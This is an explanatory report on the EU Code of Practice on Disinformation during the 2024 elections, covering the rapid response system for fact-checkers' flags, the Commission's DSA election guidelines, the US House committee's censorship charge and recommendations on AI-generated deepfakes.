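# The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in the 2024 elections: the rapid response system and the Commission's election guidelines

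## The code, the law behind it and the elections of 2024

The Code of Practice on Disinformation, which dates from 2018, is a set of voluntary commitments by online platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and civil society groups to limit the spread of false and manipulative content in the European Union. In 2024 its signatories opened a temporary channel, the rapid response system, through which fact-checkers and civil society groups could alert platforms to urgent threats to an election. In March 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU law that sets the duties of online platforms. The Commission explained how the largest platforms should reduce risks to elections and pointed to the rapid response system as good practice. Neither the system nor the guidelines require a platform to take down any particular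 post.

### Who signed the code, and who did not

The Commission assessed the first version of the code and published guidance on its shortcomings in May 2021. A stronger version followed on 16 June 2022, with 34 signatories. It has 43 commitments and 128 more specific measures, according to the signatories' page for the text, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*. Those most directly related to elections cover political advertising, fake accounts, malicious deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic) and how platforms use fact-checkers' work.

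By February 2025 the code had 42 signatories. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had signed for their main services, and smaller platforms such as Twitch and Vimeo had also signed. Eighteen signatories were fact-checkers or civil society and research organisations, among them Maldita, Pagella Politica and Reporters Without Borders. The Irish news site Gript reported that a Commission spokesman put the number of signatories at 44 before the Hungarian election of 2026. In October 2026 a French association that monitors climate coverage announced that it had signed at the Commission's invitation (Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Signing gives such groups access to the rapid response system, which is otherwise open only to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers.

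X, formerly Twitter, is the most notable platform missing from the code, which it left in May 2023 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Telegram is not a signatory either. A fact-checker who finds a false story about polling stations on X therefore cannot report it to the company through the rapid response system.

A platform can sign the code without accepting all of it. Each signatory lists the commitments and measures it accepts in a "subscription document". It may later drop any that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services, as long as it explains why, and it may leave the code by notifying the other members of the task-force that runs it.

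### The promise in Commitment 37

Under Commitment 37, signatories "commit to participate in the Permanent Task-force". The Commission chairs the task-force, which also includes representatives of EDMO, the EU's diplomatic service and the national media regulators. It decides by consensus. Its first task under Measure 37.2 is to establish a method of assessing risks and a "rapid response system" for use "in special situations like elections or crises".

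The measure is a thin basis for what the signatories later built. It does not describe a flag (a report of content, an account or a trend sent to a platform through the system), set a deadline for answering one or include a commitment to act on one. In the other mention of the system, Commitment 42, signatories agree to give the Commission "proportionate and appropriate information and data" when it asks during elections or crises, in accordance with the rapid response system. A reader of the 2022 text could reasonably have expected a reporting arrangement between platforms and the Commission.

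The channel for fact-checkers took shape only in 2024. The Code of Practice on Disinformation's *European Elections 2024* (2024), a notice by the signatories, introduced it as a time-bound framework for that year's European Parliament election. In their current questions and answers, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections*, the signatories trace the channel to Measure 37.2. Platforms have promised to take part in it, but the signatories stress that platforms review flags against their own policies and "are not committed to any specific enforcement action".

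### Articles 34 and 35, and three degrees of obligation

The binding rules are in the DSA, and the heaviest apply to very large platforms: services, search engines included, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives a plain account of the two central articles. (The board brings together the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities responsible for the DSA.)

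Under Article 34 a very large platform must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design of its service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in the law include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Under Article 35 the platform must put in place "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, taking into account their effect on freedom of expression and other fundamental rights. The law gives examples but leaves the choice of measures to the platform. If the measures are inadequate, the Commission can investigate and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

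Article 35(3) of the Digital Services Act empowers the Commission to issue guidelines recommending measures against specific risks. The Commission used this power for elections in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The guidelines generally use "shall" where they restate binding law and "should consider" or "recommends" where they give non-binding advice. The Commission drew on the code when writing them and advised platforms to draw on it when choosing their measures.

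The law, the guidelines and the code treat fact-checking differently. Articles 34 and 35 do not oblige a platform to work with fact-checkers. The guidelines give labels from independent fact-checkers as one example of how to provide users with context. In Commitment 31 of the code, signatories agree to use fact-checkers' work consistently, in every member state and language. A platform that gives up Commitment 31 does not break the law by doing so, but it still has to show that it deals with the risk to elections by other effective means.

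The legal duty also applies to companies outside the code. By October 2024 the Commission had opened formal proceedings against Meta, a signatory, and X, which was not, on matters that included platform manipulation and deceptive advertising, according to its working memo for national election officials, *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024).

### The calendar of 2024

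The Commission consulted on the guidelines from 8 February to 7 March, adopted them on 26 March and published them in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, so some references give the later date. By the end of March, Finland had already elected a president, Portugal had elected a parliament and Slovakia had held the first round of its presidential election.

Voting for the European Parliament ran from 6 to 9 June, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the guidelines. The code's signatories had reported their plans for the vote in March. On 24 April the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, activated the EU's crisis-response arrangements in information-sharing mode because of the threat of foreign interference.

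National elections fell on both sides of the European vote:

| Date in 2024 | National vote |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Croatia, parliament |
| 12 and 26 May | Lithuania, president |
| 9 June | Belgium and Bulgaria, parliaments |
| 30 June and 7 July | France, National Assembly |
| 29 September | Austria, parliament |
| 13 and 27 October | Lithuania, parliament |
| 27 October | Bulgaria, parliament (again) |
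| 24 November | Romania, president (first round, later annulled) |
| 29 November | Ireland, parliament |
| 1 December | Romania, parliament |
| 29 December | Croatia, president (first round) |

President Macron called the French election on the evening of 9 June, and the first round followed three weeks later. That schedule is difficult for any system that needs weeks of preparation.

### From code of practice to code of conduct

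The signatories drafted the 2022 text intending it to become a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA, which covers voluntary codes. They asked for that status in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and the board each gave a favourable opinion on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July 2025. The text has since been called the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The signatories made only technical amendments and small adjustments to the preamble.

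The code's legal weight changed. An independent auditor now checks every year whether each very large platform that has signed the code keeps its commitments. After a negative finding, the platform has a month to address the auditor's recommendations and must report to the Commission on what it has done, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that has also signed the code. The Commission also treats the code as a benchmark, and its *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) states that "full adherence" may count as an appropriate way of mitigating risk under the DSA.

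The platforms cut their commitments in January 2025, just before these became auditable. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), the number of measures accepted by eleven services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok fell from 855 in 2022 to 586 in 2025, or by 31 per cent. Measures in support of fact-checkers fell from 73 to 26, those on political advertising from 105 to 47 and those on research from 82 to 39. On average, a service now subscribes to about 53 of the 132 items on offer, many of which concern the running of the code rather than disinformation itself.

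Some of the platforms' reasons for dropping measures are easier to accept than others. Google and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because, they said, they did not carry political advertisements or would soon stop. Democracy Reporting International objects that a ban also has to be enforced and reported on. LinkedIn called the fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risk profile, although its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election-related risks, including misinformation, as "high". Google also left the fact-checking chapter, for both Search and YouTube. Yet *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), which graded the platforms' reports for the first half of 2024, gave only Google a "high" mark for cooperating with fact-checkers and integrating their work. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but put them under review,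 and TikTok made its own conditional on similar services doing the same.

The Commission has limited means of reversing such decisions. Digital Journal reported that an EU official conceded that if Meta wanted to withdraw from its commitments, "we cannot force them to stay". The official added that signing the code does not create a presumption that a platform complies with the DSA. The pressure is indirect, because a platform that declines a measure may have to justify what it does instead.

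The conversion changed little for the rapid response system. Measure 37.2 kept its wording, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Google Search and LinkedIn all kept the six measures on the task-force. Microsoft Advertising dropped Measure 37.2, but this is a small loss because the system is aimed mainly at posts and accounts. Participation is still voluntary, and platforms still have no duty to act on a flag. The annual audit may not add much either, because Commitment 37 only requires signatories to report how they take part in the task-force's work. Auditors have no figure for response times or flags acted on against which to measure a platform.

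The Commission and the board did ask for more. In its press release of 13 February 2025, the European Commission urged signatories to finish the rapid response system promptly so that it would cover all national elections and crises. The signatories now say they activate it for every European and national election. But the companies that receive the flags have meanwhile loosened their other ties to those who send them. YouTube, for example, still takes part in the system but no longer subscribes to any measure on fact-checking. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a study based partly on a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found them still "largely peripheral" and poorly informed about how their work affects platforms' decisions.

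### Other channels with similar names or purposes

There are several other ways to warn platforms or governments about harmful content. They differ from the rapid response system in who may use them and what a platform must do next.

| Channel | Who raises the alarm | Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response system | Non-platform signatories and EDMO | Threats to an election, including lawful content | Review under its own policies; no promised action |
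| Trusted flaggers (DSA Article 22) | Organisations with official status | Illegal content | Give the notice priority and decide without undue delay |
| Crisis mechanism (DSA Article 36) | The Commission, on the board's recommendation | Serious threats to public security or public health | Assess its role, take measures and report back |
| Rapid Alert System | EU governments and institutions | Disinformation campaigns | Nothing; governments use it among themselves |
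| Platforms' own channels for authorities | Electoral commissions, regulators and other public bodies | Whatever the platform accepts | Depends on the platform's terms |

The rapid response system is most likely to be confused with trusted flagging, since some organisations could use both. A Digital Services Coordinator grants trusted flagger status to applicants that prove their expertise in detecting illegal content and their independence from platforms, as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Trusted flaggers*. Platforms must then by law handle their notices first, but these notices cover only illegal content. A fabricated story about a candidate may break no law, in which case the rapid response system is more useful.

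The crisis mechanism runs in the opposite direction, from the Commission to the platforms, and is compulsory. Article 36, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, allows its use only in "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recital on the mechanism, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, gives armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. Lies about an election are not enough on their own to meet that test.

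The similarly named Rapid Alert System has a quite different membership from the rapid response system. It is run by the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), and lets member states and EU institutions share what they know about disinformation campaigns and coordinate their responses. The EEAS factsheet *Rapid Alert System* (2019) lists flagging serious cases to online platforms as one possible outcome. Fact-checkers do not file reports through the system.

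The Commission gives the rapid response system logistical support, but neither it nor any national authority may flag content through the system. An electoral commission that wants a post removed has to go directly to the platform, through whatever contact point the company offers, or, if the post is illegal, rely on a formal order from a competent authority.

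## Flagging a threat through the rapid response system, and its first use in June 2024

Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, a false claim spread in Italy that a low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU, according to EDMO's *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections*. To see how a flag works in the rapid response system, suppose an Italian fact-checker finds this claim spreading on Facebook a week before the vote.

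### Who may send a flag, and when

To flag a threat, a fact-checker needs access to the rapid response system, either as a signatory of the code or through EDMO. According to the signatories' questions and answers on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, the participants in any one election are usually the signatories who know the country and its language, together with the local EDMO hub. Italy is well served because Pagella Politica has signed the code and its deputy director, Tommaso Canetta, coordinates EDMO's fact-checking. A newsroom that has not signed must either persuade a signatory or its EDMO hub to send the flag or use the reporting tools open to any user.

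The channel now opens automatically four weeks before voting day and closes one week after the election ends. The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation gave no dates in their 2024 launch notice, but one user's records show roughly when the system was in use that year. Democracy Reporting International says in its report for January to September 2024, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that it sent the first notification, which concerned suspicious TikTok accounts. Its study of those accounts is dated 7 May, 30 days before voting began. A fourth study, on accounts active in the French parliamentary election, is dated 4 July. The signatories had agreed with the Commission to keep the system running for that campaign, so its first period of use probably lasted about two months.

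Opening the channel for a fixed period has two weaknesses. Voters may already know a story that began in the winter by the time the channel opens, and a snap election such as France's can leave less than four weeks before the vote.

### From the ordinary report to the platform's answer

Before using the channel, the fact-checker should report the Italian story through Facebook's ordinary tools. The signatories ask for this with every flag, and each platform's internal escalation procedures still apply. The extra step takes time when time is shortest, and the ordinary tools may not work well. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's paper *Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports a survey of 33 fact-checking organisations in 25 countries. About 85 per cent of them called YouTube's responses to disinformation inadequate, ineffective or non-existent, compared with 21 per cent for Facebook.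 Respondents gave YouTube's ineffective flagging system as one reason.

Next, the sender decides whether to flag a post, an account or a trend. A rule breach is easiest to show for a single post, but copies of the story stay up. Flagging an account can address more of the content, but it requires evidence about who runs the account or how it behaves. Flagging a trend, such as the same claim appearing in many places at once, may describe the threat best. However, a trend is the hardest to act on if the platform's rules deal with particular posts and accounts, and the flag may then lead to a discussion without a decision.

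EDMO describes the system as a tool for "a limited number of exceptionally severe cases", so flagging every false story would misuse it. Science Feedback's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* suggests a practical test, since the fact-checking organisation flagged election-related disinformation that was likely to breach a platform's guidelines or the law. Falsehood alone may not be enough, because platforms judge flags by their own policies.

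Meta is then free to remove the Italian post, label it with the correct information or leave it alone. Even where a rule clearly exists, a platform may apply it unevenly. Democracy Reporting International complained in *The Big Loophole (and how to close it)* that TikTok had removed some of the accounts the group identified and left many others active because it interpreted its own policies inconsistently.

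The sender should then hear back, though the public rules set no deadline. The European Commission describes the system as offering "the possibility of quick reaction and feedback by platforms", which does not guarantee either. Platforms may also give feedback only orally. A fact-checker can learn from a conversation but has no written record to cite if a similar case later receives a different answer.

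The last step is public reporting. When the signatories launched the system, they promised to describe their experience of it in their periodic reports. Under the guidance reproduced in Democracy Reporting International's report, they are asked to describe specific actions in entries of no more than about 2,000 characters. They are not asked for the number of flags, the time each platform took or the outcome, so they can follow the guidance and still publish accounts that cannot be combined into totals.

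### Eighteen notifications before the vote

EDMO provided the overall figures for the system's first use. It also had a separate channel for contacting X, because X had left the code.

| Before the June 2024 vote | Rapid response system | Separate channel to X |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 18 (Meta 7, YouTube 6, TikTok 5) | 4 |
| Answered | 18 | 2 |
| Full or partial removal or ban | 12 | 2 (partial) |
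| Label | 2 | 0 |
| Label and other measures | 1 | 0 |
| No breach found, no action | 3 | 0 |
| Not addressed | 0 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 18 notifications led to some action. The comparison with X favours the code, but it is based on only four cases. Those cases are consistent with the EFCSN survey, in which nearly nine in ten fact-checkers considered X's responses to disinformation inadequate, ineffective or non-existent.

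EDMO did not publish a list of what the notifications contained, but Science Feedback gives the best idea of the range. It assigned one full-time employee to "online patrols" and flagged material from EU-sanctioned Russian media that was still available on various platforms despite the law. It also flagged defamation, misleading claims about Covid-19, conspiracy theories about the shooting of the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, on 15 May, and fake accounts impersonating politicians or parties. Other accounts, based in Africa, bought advertisements aimed at French audiences and attacked French politicians with messages close to Russia's.

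Little of this concerned voting procedures. Some of it was illegal, and some was false or misleading material that had circulated for years and had at most an indirect connection with the European Parliament. The signatories' definition, a threat to "the integrity of the electoral process", is loose enough to cover most of it. That helps a fact-checker with an unusual case, but it also makes it harder to answer people who suspect that the system covers ordinary political argument.

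Democracy Reporting International used the channel only to report what it called "murky accounts", TikTok accounts of unclear origin that promoted a politician or party, sometimes by posing as the politician. Between May and July it sent four notifications covering 116 accounts linked to 31 candidates or parties in 15 member states. TikTok had removed 53 of the accounts by September.

### What the figure of 18 covers

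Those four notifications covered an average of 29 accounts each, so the number of notifications is a poor measure of the amount of content at stake. EDMO's category of removals includes partial ones, so a notification that named 30 accounts could count among the 12 successes even if TikTok removed only three of the accounts.

The figure also covers only the period up to the vote. If Democracy Reporting International sent its notifications when it published the matching studies, two (7 and 24 May) came before the election and would be among TikTok's five. The other two (11 June and 4 July) came afterwards, which would bring the system's total to at least 20 notifications by early July.

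It is less certain that 18 is the complete count even for the weeks before the vote. EDMO presents it as the total for the whole system, and was well placed to know because it both monitored and used the channel. Other signatories' accounts give no total to compare it with. Science Feedback mentions only "a number of pieces of content". The EFCSN's account of its election work focuses on its own projects, and the network does not list the elections group among the parts of the task-force it belongs to. The platforms published their reports on 24 September 2024. *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Ó Fathaigh, 2024), which summarises three of them, notes that TikTok took part in the system but gives no count of flags. The most reasonable reading is that 18 covers all notifications before the vote, though this relies on EDMO's account alone.

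According to Ó Fathaigh's summary, Meta connected 23 national election authorities to its own reporting channel and 13 Digital Services Coordinators to its channels for governments. EDMO's 18 notifications do not include anything these bodies sent.

### A good result in an easy test

EDMO concluded that the system had performed well in general, and the response rate supports that. One of its reservations was that no major disinformation incident occurred in the last days or hours before the vote, so the platforms' handling of one went untested. Fact-checkers had most feared a convincing fake recording released too late to debunk. The system has no deadline and asks for an ordinary report first, so it might have coped badly with such a recording on a Saturday night. EDMO gives no response times for the cases that did arise, so it is unclear how quickly the platforms acted.

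Canetta suggested after the election that the readiness of institutions, platforms and fact-checkers could have deterred hostile actors from a last-minute attempt. This is possible, but the final weekend would also have been quiet if nobody had planned anything, and the June record does not show which explanation is right.

In June 2024, two thirds of the notifications ended in full or partial removal. The removals troubled EDMO, although it had sent flags itself. It would reserve removal for exceptional situations, such as illegal conduct or a high risk of imminent harm to individuals, and otherwise prefers labels that give people more information. It argued that removing a post without explanation feeds conspiracy theories and can turn those who spread disinformation into "martyrs" of free expression.

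Part of that share probably reflects what the senders chose to flag. If they pick content that is likely to break a rule, and the platform checks it against its rules, the platform will tend to remove it. Some removals may also have met EDMO's own exception, since sanctioned media and defamation can be matters of law. Platforms also need a working labelling system before they can attach labels. Fact-checkers in the EFCSN survey complained that YouTube, which received a third of the notifications, lacked fact-checking and labelling. The network noted that TikTok users might see that a video was "unverified" without being able to find out why. To label more content, platforms would therefore need to change their services as well as show more restraint in handling flags.

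The system's two best-documented users made only modest claims about whether such a channel protects an election. Science Feedback detected no extremely acute incident specific to the vote and saw the election mainly as a time when existing falsehoods spread faster. It called the system "an extremely useful complement" to sustained work on disinformation, but not a replacement for it. It increased its monitoring because the channel offered some insight into how platforms make decisions. EDMO likewise compared disinformation to dripping water that wears away rock over years. Its monthly figures partly support this. Claims about the EU rose from 5 per cent of the fact-checks its network reported in January 2024 to 15 per cent in May, and the channel was open for only the last part of that rise.

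These assessments come from people with a stake in the system. An EDMO representative co-chaired the working group that created it and, by EDMO's account, played a decisive role in the negotiations. EDMO was frank about the weaknesses, and the figures may be right, but an independent count would be useful.

### The charge of censorship

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an interim report by the Republican majority staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, judges the rapid response system much more harshly. It draws on internal documents that the committee obtained from technology companies by subpoena. The report calls the system a "censorship apparatus" that the Commission activates before elections. It says that fact-checkers approved by the Commission make "priority censorship requests", and that these have "almost exclusively targeted the ruling party's opposition".

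The Commission rejected the report as a whole. One of its spokesmen called the allegations "Pure nonsense. Completely unfounded", as quoted in Thunder's *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*, an article sympathetic to the committee. The signatories' rules are a more specific rebuttal, since they bar officials from flagging content, limit the Commission to a logistical role and leave platforms free to refuse. *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' earlier response to the majority's first report of July 2025, is less useful here because it defends the DSA as a law that requires companies to remove illegal content, whereas flags can also concern lawful posts.

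Several of the committee's claims about the system are weakly supported. The staff cite the signatories' launch notice for the statement that Commission-approved fact-checkers make the requests, but the notice does not mention Commission approval. The Commission does have some influence over who takes part because it can invite groups to sign. The staff's list of elections for which the Commission activated the system starts with France and omits the June European election. The chapter on that election relies instead on TikTok's statement to the Commission that it had removed over 45,000 pieces of misinformation. TikTok received five notifications through the system before the vote, so nearly all of those removals must have had another origin unless the notifications covered an enormous number of items.

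In June, the platforms treated flags as non-binding. They declined to act on three notifications, and in September more than half of the murky accounts that Democracy Reporting International had identified were still on TikTok.

There is more evidence for the claim of political bias. About 79 per cent of those 116 accounts supported far-right candidates or parties. Democracy Reporting International states that it examined accounts from across the political spectrum, and it complained about their hidden or false identities, not their opinions. Still, its first study dealt specifically with accounts supporting Germany's AfD and France's Rassemblement National. The share might be high because such accounts were most common on the far right, or because researchers looked hardest there. One group's work on one platform cannot settle the question without a similar breakdown of the other notifications.

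The committee's strongest evidence concerns the pressure surrounding the system. In a June 2023 internal email, Google staff wrote that they did not "really have a choice" about joining the EU's voluntary initiatives. Minutes from June 2024 record that the Commission told platforms at meetings held under the DSA that it was "actively monitoring" them and would not hesitate to take enforcement action. A platform deciding how to respond to a flag during those weeks had reason to consider how the Commission, which could fine it, would view a refusal.

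Officials may also have known what the flags contained. EDMO says the system notifies EU institutions of incidents as well as the platforms concerned, which goes further than logistical support. In Romania later that year, according to the committee, a fact-checker copied Commission officials into its requests to TikTok. This does not show that officials chose the targets, and the staff's passage on the system cites no case in which an official selected content for a flag. But a regulator that sees the flags can influence how platforms respond to them, even if it sends none itself.

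The ban on official flags also doesn't stop officials from contacting platforms directly. Four days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, the Commission sent TikTok a list of at least 63 "problematic" accounts, according to the House Judiciary Committee. According to the list, some of them probably complied with TikTok's rules. TikTok banned 19. The rapid response system did not exist yet, but its rules would not have prevented the Commission from sending the list. The list is stronger evidence of official involvement than anything the committee's staff present about the system.

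Outsiders cannot tell how the Commission behaved inside the system in June 2024. The meetings about activating it for particular elections are open only to signatories, and the questions and answers leave unclear whether Commission staff attend as part of their logistical support. Half of the platforms' answers to the 18 notifications were purely oral. EDMO's figures do not identify the posts, the senders, the rules applied or how long decisions took, so they cannot be used to check either the committee's claim that the flags targeted the opposition or the signatories' assurance that the Commission only helped with the arrangements.

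## What the election guidelines ask of platforms, including on generative AI

In its spring 2024 election guidelines, the Commission asked platforms to record figures including the response times missing from EDMO's account of June 2024. The guidelines cover everything a platform does about an election, and flags from fact-checkers are a small part of that. They apply to national and European Parliament elections, and to regional votes, local votes and referendums if a platform's own assessment finds a risk.

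### From six months before the vote to the review afterwards

The European Commission recommends that very large platforms have their measures for a national election working "at least one to six months" before the electoral period and keep them in place for at least a month after the vote. The range is wide because the lead time depends on the risk and on national campaign rules. Even the shortest recommended period is longer than the time the rapid response system stays open.

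The guidelines came late for the European vote. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the March text would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted it, which it planned to do by late April. That left about six weeks before voting began, so a platform that waited for the final text could manage little more than the one-month minimum.

Before each election, the platform should consider setting up a clearly identifiable internal team whose members know the country and its language. The team should cover content moderation, fact-checking, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for coordinated, deceptive attempts by foreign actors to influence public debate. It should also work with outside experts such as the EDMO hubs.

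Other measures the Commission advises include panels with official voting information, labels on fact-checked posts and state-controlled accounts, and a tool for influencers to declare paid political content. It also advises platforms to make election disinformation less prominent in recommendations, stop it from earning advertising money, and test whether each measure works, for example by comparing users who see a new feature with users who don't.

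For emergencies, the platform should have an incident response mechanism that involves senior leadership. Staff should agree on the procedure and rehearse it beforehand, and document their decisions. The Commission also suggests a "follow the sun" arrangement, in which offices around the world cover all time zones, so that someone is on duty if, for example, a fake recording is released on a Saturday night.

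After the election, the platform should review its performance, including the average and distribution of its response times to flags from users and outside organisations, and the reach of the content it acted on. The distribution matters because one urgent flag can wait two days even when the average is two hours. The Commission recommends, but does not require, publishing a version of the review with details of how promptly the platform worked with outside groups. Platforms did report in response to the guidelines, and the Commission used those reports for its 2024 memo to election officials.

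### What the guidelines add to the rapid response system

The Commission treats the code as a source of industry standards for all very large platforms, including those that have not signed it. It cites the rapid response system as a good example of a forum where platforms can learn from people familiar with an election, and of a channel that feeds into their own incident response. The system was still new when the Commission drafted the guidelines, which describe it in one passage as part of an "existing and active" forum and in another as a system "to be established".

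The instructions to signatories are more specific for European Parliament elections. Signatories should take full part in the work, including through "effective participation in the rapid response system", follow up flags in good time, and assess afterwards how efficient and timely the cooperation was. For elections in general, the Commission wants platforms and the other signatories to agree on a procedure with rapid feedback and "swift, efficient, and appropriate follow-up", which is more than the signatories commit to in their own rules.

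The guidelines do not make the rapid response system compulsory. The binding duty still comes from Article 35 of the DSA, and the Commission could not fine a platform merely for departing from the guidelines. If a platform ignored every flag, the Commission could ask how else it learns of urgent threats from people who know the country, and an unconvincing answer would count against it in an investigation. One unanswered flag would prove very little, and even a perfect record of answering flags would not prove much, because it doesn't cover the platform's recommender system or advertising.

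Companies outside the code can cooperate with fact-checkers in other ways, as X did through its separate channel with EDMO. The Commission offers to review any platform's election measures before or after a vote. Its feedback would not be a full assessment of compliance, so a favourable review gives no immunity.

### Recommendations on generative AI

The Commission makes separate recommendations for services people can use to create deceptive AI content and for those they can use to spread it. A social network with a built-in image generator falls under both. All the measures apply only as far as they are technically feasible.

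A service that creates content should:

- make AI-generated content detectable through watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin or similar techniques, above all when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties
- base election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, as far as possible, and represent those sources accurately
- warn users about possible errors, direct them to authoritative sources and guard against the creation of false content that could strongly influence their behaviour
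- carry out and document "red-teaming" before release, in which staff and outside experts try to make the system misbehave on election topics, and then release it in stages
- set performance measures for safety and for the accuracy of election answers, monitor them and correct problems
- filter prompts and use other safeguards against illegal or manipulative uses
- name the specific sources behind a text answer where possible, or give users another way to check it

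A service that spreads content should:

- write and enforce terms of service that sharply reduce the reach of false AI content about the electoral process, explain publicly how it does so and share information about such content with fact-checkers
- label deepfakes clearly, test the labels, give users simple tools for labelling their own material and keep the label on a post when other users share it on the platform
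- let advertisers label AI-generated content and require them to do so
- adapt its moderation and algorithms to detect watermarks and other marks, in cooperation with AI companies
- include generative AI in its media literacy work, for instance by explaining how people misuse it

Much deceptive AI content is legal. The Commission tells platforms that make rules against such content to consider the effect on freedom of expression, "including political expression, parody and satire", particularly before deciding what kinds of content to ban and remove. It does not define satire, so platforms have to decide what counts.

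The recommendations on creating content apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. In 2024 these did not include ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. The Commission designated it a very large search engine only in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. A small company that sells voice-cloning software is still outside the guidelines.

### A faked recording of a candidate

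In June 2024, fact-checkers feared that fakes would appear just before the vote. For example, a short audio clip made with a voice-cloning tool could appear on a very large platform on the Friday before a Sunday vote, in which a candidate seems to assure a donor that the count has been arranged. EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024) identifies a precedent in Slovakia's election of September 2023.

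If the tool belongs to a designated service, a filter might block the forger's request, especially if red-teaming has exposed earlier ways around it. If the filter fails, the tool should leave a watermark in the audio. The recommendations on sources and accuracy don't help here because they are meant for people who want a correct answer. A tool outside the guidelines may have no filter and add no watermark.

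If the platform's software then finds a mark, the platform can label the clip, and the label should stay on as users share the post. But the recommendation covers only sharing on the same platform. Someone who plays the clip aloud, records it on a phone and sends the recording through another app creates a copy without the label, and perhaps without a detectable watermark.

If the software misses the clip, a fact-checker may still catch it. After reporting it through the ordinary tools, the fact-checker flags it through the rapid response system, and the platform's incident team decides whether to label the clip, limit its reach, remove it or leave it alone. Because the clip alleges a rigged count, it clearly falls under the advice to reduce the reach of false AI content about the electoral process. If the fake candidate had insulted pensioners instead, that advice would not fit well, and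 the platform would have to rely on the label and on the Commission's broader advice not to let recommender systems amplify deceptive AI content. If a comedian had made the clip as an obvious joke, a label would probably be enough.

The platform's review should then include the time from flag to decision. A review published weeks later can't help voters in this emergency, but it would let the fact-checker see whether the delay was typical.

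### How much AI content appeared in June 2024

The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz reported in *Even without a flood of deepfakes, disinformation still overshadowed this year’s EP-elections* (2024) that AI-generated disinformation had reached unprecedented levels in the Slovak campaign of autumn 2023 and then in the Polish one. It concluded that the surge many people expected in the June European Parliament elections did not happen.

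EDMO's monthly figures are consistent with this. They come from a questionnaire to the network's fact-checkers, which 34 organisations answered for each month. In May 2024, 59 of their 1,643 fact-checking articles concerned AI-generated content. In June, 67 of 1,750 did, according to EDMO's *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024). The share was about 4 per cent in both months, compared with 12 per cent for articles about the EU in June.

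These figures are shares of what fact-checkers wrote about and do not measure how many people saw each item. They include only the AI content that fact-checkers recognised. They also cover every subject, so the share for the election alone is unknown. One of the AI items in June was a video with a cloned voice, made to look like a news agency's work, which claimed that Slovak flags were banned from the European football championship.

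Much of the false material about voting was of a kind that predates generative AI. In Germany, people spread the claim that ballots with a hole or a cut corner were invalid, and posts in Germany and Spain encouraged voters to mark or sign their ballots in ways that would spoil them. Watermarks don't help against such claims. The Commission's advice to show users official information on how to vote suited this campaign better than most of its advice on AI.

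The low figures are not evidence that the AI measures worked, since EDMO had predicted that the limits of the technology at the time would keep AI content from circulating on a massive scale. According to EDMO, OpenAI disclosed at the end of May 2024 that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools, apparently without much benefit. The Commission, like EDMO, found no major incident, according to Fakti's *European Parliament elections withstood waves of disinformation* (2024), which drew on a Politico report.

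EDMO's reason for calm is much weaker now because AI systems have improved enormously since 2024. Fact-checkers found AI-generated videos aimed at candidates on all sides in Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). EDMO's count also misses mistakes in chatbots' answers. When a voter asks a chatbot about polling rules, the answer is private, so fact-checkers don't see a mistake unless someone tests the chatbot. A 4 per cent share of fact-checks is therefore no reason to drop the advice on accurate election answers.

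### Labels that the AI Act now requires

In 2024 the Commission advised platforms to follow the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act before they became binding. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems must design them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to content that AI has generated or altered. Deployers, meaning those who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. Systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

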